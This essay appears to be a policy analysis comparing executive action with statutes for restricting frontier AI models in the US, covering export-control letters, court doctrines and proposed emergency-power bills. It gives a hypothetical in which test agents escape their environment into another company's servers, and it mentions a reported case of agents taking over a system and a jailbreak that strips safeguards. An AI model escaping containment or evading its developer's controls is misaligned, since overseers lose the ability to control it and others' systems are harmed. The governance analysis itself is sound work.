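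| | Existing powers, used by the executive | A new statute |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | One day from Amazon's warning to the letter that took Fable 5 offline | No federal AI safety law after months of Senate talks |
| **Legal authority** | No court decided whether using Fable 5 counts as an export | The EU AI Act expressly covers general-purpose models |
| **Equal treatment** | The June letter covered one company | SB 53 covers every developer above the same thresholds |
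| **Stated standards** | The letter lifting the order set no criteria for reimposing it | The FRONTIER Act defines the risk that justifies an order |
| **Court review** | Legion dropped its lawsuit when access returned, before any ruling | Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval before a model is blocked |
| **Secrecy** | The August testing framework is still unpublished | Anyone can read the RAISE Act |
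| **Penalties** | The old law fixes them: a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison under Biden's reporting rules | Legislators can fit them to the industry: up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU |
| **Durability** | Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day in office | SB 53 remains in force despite Trump's order against state AI laws |

Two entries in the right-hand column come from bills that Congress has not passed. A statute can also have the same faults as a letter. For example, the export-control law limits court review.

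### The case for executive action

Speed matters most in a new model's first weeks, before attackers have substitutes. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in a day because it skipped public comment and interagency review. Executive action that includes public comment can be slow, as with the Biden administration's unfinished reporting rule.

Officials also have information that legislators cannot easily use. The NSA can combine a test result with intelligence about who is trying to obtain a model. Some members of Congress see classified material, but Congress cannot debate and vote each time an agency learns of a dangerous jailbreak. This is a good reason to let officials make decisions about individual models, but a weaker reason to let them rely on export law, since Congress could give them the power through a law written for such decisions.

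Executive controls are also easy to adjust. Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed the June controls, eased them for approved organisations and then lifted them within 18 days. Each change would have needed a vote in both chambers if Congress had written the terms into law. But companies find it hard to plan around terms that one official can change at any time.

### The case for legislation

In June the administration required Anthropic to get a licence and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. OpenAI could have refused without breaking a rule, but Anthropic risked criminal penalties. A statute with a common threshold would put both companies through the same procedure. Congress also has less freedom than an agency to punish a single company, because the Constitution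 forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or firm without a trial.

Only Congress can provide the money for testing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Rasser reports that its British counterpart spends about ten times as much, and that the Institute for Progress estimates a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. According to S&P Global, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has also asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

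New legislation does not guarantee funding. The FRONTIER Act would appropriate nothing for the official who would run its system, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute posted on LessWrong.

The same essay uses the Cyber Safety Review Board to show how fragile a body without a statute can be. The Biden administration created the board in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. In 2024 it published a detailed report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, during its investigation of a breach of American telecoms networks. The transportation board, which Congress established by law, has lasted about 60 years under presidents of both parties.

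CAISI has already changed with the presidency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration restructured it to focus on security (Liu 2026, *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*).

### Deadlock, outdated thresholds and lobbying

A single failed negotiation can hold up federal legislation for months. Semafor reported that the Senate draft from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, and their talks stalled in September.

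Laws can also go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) defends numerical thresholds by comparing them to speed limits, which are useful even though 65 miles an hour is not very different from 66. But it expects thresholds for AI to need regular updates. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) accepted that dangerous models may come to need less computing power to train, and that a threshold based on what models can do may then make more sense.

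The Canary Institute essay would let officials lower the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, which the bill allows them only to raise.

Companies influence bills before they are published. Semafor reported that frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the Senate draft before its release. Punchbowl's sources said disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk. That account suggests that developers who publicly support regulation may not support a particular bill.

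Companies lobby executive officials as well as legislators, often more privately, as they did before Trump dropped the planned 90-day review. Once senators introduce a bill, opponents can at least read it and argue against it before the vote.

### How courts treat old statutes

Officials who apply an old law to AI have to persuade a court that the law reaches that far, and recent rulings have made this harder.

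From 1984 to 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still give an agency discretion, but the courts decide the limits of that discretion.

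In a case about the June letter, a judge would therefore decide independently whether the Export Control Reform Act covers a foreign customer's use of a model on American servers. The Commerce Department would have two replies:

- *Loper Bright* relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress exempted most export-control decisions. A company could answer that the Court also relied on a much older principle, that interpreting the law is the judges' job.
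- Judges may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations when the text is truly ambiguous. This would probably help the department little, because its past guidance treated remote use of software as something other than an export, and courts are wary of sudden reversals.

#### The major questions doctrine

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine and ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to push power companies away from coal under a seldom-used provision.

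In the tariff ruling of February 2026, Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", as Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026) reports. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined his sections on the doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), so that statement does not bind lower courts.

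Legion cited the doctrine in its lawsuit over Fable 5, Rasser notes, but no judge ruled on the argument. The government would have had a stronger case than it did on tariffs. According to the law firm Venable (2026), Roberts stressed that tariffs involve Congress's power of the purse, whereas an export licence is not a tax. IEEPA also never mentions tariffs, while the Export Control Reform Act explicitly provides for licences and for letters that require them. The government's position would weaken if officials used such letters to create a general licensing system for AI, which the act does not mention.

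#### Deference on national security

Courts give the executive more freedom when it cites national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a security clearance. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld limits on entry from several countries, largely because of the government's stated security reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, had written in 2025 that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

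Courts defer most on facts and predictions. A judge might accept the NSA's opinion that attackers could strip Fable 5 of its safeguards and still find that answering a foreign customer's prompt is not an export. The opposite rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show how uncertain the outcome can be.

The TikTok cases show how much a new statute can help. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to ban dealings with the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the ban that autumn because of IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which Legion later relied on too. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose its American app stores and hosting. The main security concern, Chinese access to Americans' data, was much the same as in 2020, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025.

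Even so, the statute depended on the president to enforce it. Trump told the Justice Department not to do so through most of 2025, while he looked for a buyer.

### One escape under six instruments

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased prototype. Agents running on it leave the test environment and enter another company's servers, and the developer's staff find out the next day. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The developer has signed the September accord and sells older models in Europe.

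| | Does it apply? | Who decides? | How soon? | On what proof? | What review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is-informed letter** | Only to exports, including foreign employees' access to the weights | Commerce Department | Immediately | On the June grounds, a risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Courts can hear claims that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |
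| **June 2 framework** | Only if the developer volunteers the prototype | The NSA director decides whether the model is covered | Up to 30 days of testing, with no deadline after an incident | Classified tests of hacking ability | None in the order |
| **September accord** | Yes, as a promise to control models during training | The company, its auditor and its board | No deadline for incidents | No stated standard | Board committee |
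| **Warner's July bill** | Only if the developer plans to sell the model | The NSA tests it, but no one can block it | At least 21 days before release | Skill at tasks that pose a serious risk | No blocking order to review |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Probably | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | After the department makes its case | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The judge decides before any order |
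| **EU AI Act** | Disputed for the prototype, but yes for models on sale | European Commission | It can request information immediately, but must allow at least 21 days for a reply before a fine | For interim measures, an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Court of Justice of the European Union |

None of the six gives an official a clear power to stop the test the next day because of the escape alone. The is-informed letter is the fastest, but it would lock out foreign employees while their American colleagues kept working. The letter would be more relevant if the agents had copied the model's weights to a server abroad, although by then the weights would have left the country.

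Anthropic's draft comes closer, because it lists a model that evades its developer's controls among the causes of catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny reports that the draft also names internal use among the activities that other agencies may not suspend, which suggests that a judge's order could cover a test. A first order would last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). But a small intrusion would not meet the threshold for damage, so the department would need to show that the agents could soon do something much worse, such as disabling a power grid. The penalties for disobeying an order are unknown, because the amounts in the draft were still blank or in brackets.

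Several instruments would keep the government better informed. Anthropic's draft would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and Warner's September bill would also make incident reports mandatory. The European Commission could demand documents as soon as it heard of the escape.

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the main bills in Congress that would let an official directly suspend internal use of a model. In the Canary Institute essay's reading, the act's reporting rule would cover any model that breaks out of a test. But the emergency power to suspend use requires an imminent catastrophic risk. The essay also notes that the act gives the department no power to subpoena the developer's records, so officials might not learn enough to judge that risk.

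A developer will often stop a test itself after an escape. The greater danger is that it restarts too early, as OpenAI did on July 7 after shutting down the system its agents had taken over. Congress could address this with a narrower power than suspending the model, such as the power to keep the test closed until an outside auditor has checked its containment. A mistaken order would only delay research, so officials could act on less evidence.

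### Emergency powers written by Congress

Congress can combine the two routes by writing the rules itself and leaving decisions about particular models to officials. Proposals of this kind usually have four parts:

- a defined trigger, so that a company knows what can lead to an order
- a time limit, so that an order ends unless officials justify it again
- written reasons, so that the company can answer the evidence
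- prompt review, so that a judge can correct a mistake while it still matters.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has all four, though its review comes late. The U.S. House text also allows orders that apply only to certain users, uses or means of access, or only while a safeguard is missing. In June, officials could have used such a power to restrict hacking tasks on Fable 5 while leaving the rest of the service running. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a company's request to lift an order. If a company sued over a final order, the court would have 10 days to set a schedule. Any restriction imposed on the same grounds outside this procedure would be unenforceable.

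#### Proposals from outside Congress

Calls for an emergency power predate Mythos. A model bill that Mowshowitz describes in *RTFB* would have created a federal agency for frontier AI with power to act on imminent threats. After the June order, Rozenshtein called on Congress to write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the Atlantic Council, proposes a law that would separate the agency that judges a model from the one that restricts it. The Bureau of Industry and Security could act only on a written finding from CAISI. Before suspending a model in public use, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal.

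This rule might have prevented the June order, because CAISI reportedly thought Fable 5's safeguards were very strong. But requiring ongoing harm is too strict for the most serious cases. If a developer had put a model like Mythos Preview on sale to everyone, officials would have needed to act before the first major attack.

Rasser would turn CAISI into an independent agency that reviews each frontier model for 30 days before release. For an urgent threat, it would complete a first review in 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to confirm the threat independently and publish its reasons within 30 days, or the order would lapse. He also matches the remedy to the danger:

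| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| **A narrow jailbreak** | A patch and monitoring |
| **A moderate increase in the risk of misuse** | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| **A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass** | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| **An acute threat to national security** | An emergency order and a classified review |

The Fable 5 jailbreak belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account and in the third or fourth by the NSA's reported view. The table would have given officials an option short of removing the model worldwide while they investigated, though it would not have settled that disagreement.

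Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a regulator to set safety standards that can become stricter but never looser. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes an emergency power, subject to prompt judicial review, for threats the standards do not cover. The group's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would have the whole scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

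Developers disagree about how much power an evaluator's findings should have. OpenAI's June proposal gave its evaluator no power to block a model, while Anthropic's would have let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

#### Objections to these proposals

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for later administrations. Rasser answers that political influence is already worse without a statute, since the June order began with a private report from one company about another's product. He would add fixed terms for the agency's leaders, rules on conflicts of interest and several competing evaluators.

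Fixed terms may now offer less protection than he hopes. According to the Canary Institute essay, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, so a president could dismiss the agency's leaders before their terms ended. The FRONTIER Act offers no such protection, because its decision-maker is the Commerce Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure. Under either design, much of the protection against political misuse would have to come from the courts.

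Some critics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in 72 hours, when developers test their own for months. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results from its pre-release review. That is plausible for a jailbreak in a released model, but less so for an escape from an internal test, because the agency might never have examined the prototype.

Time limits can also become a formality. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. The FRONTIER Act does not limit the number of 90-day renewals, although each requires a new finding that a company can challenge. Congress could require its own approval for any order that lasts longer than, say, six months.

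An emergency power may also discourage companies from sharing information. The Atlantic Council piece warns that developers may stop telling CAISI about problems if their disclosures can lead to restrictions. It suggests that the threshold for a review should not depend on what a company volunteers. Compulsory incident reports would be a better basis for that threshold than voluntary ones, because a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping quiet.

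A statute would still face constitutional challenges. A writer at the Cato Institute raised free-speech concerns about both the House discussion draft and the June order. Narrow orders would be easier to defend than a complete ban, because the government would only have to justify restricting a model's dangerous uses.
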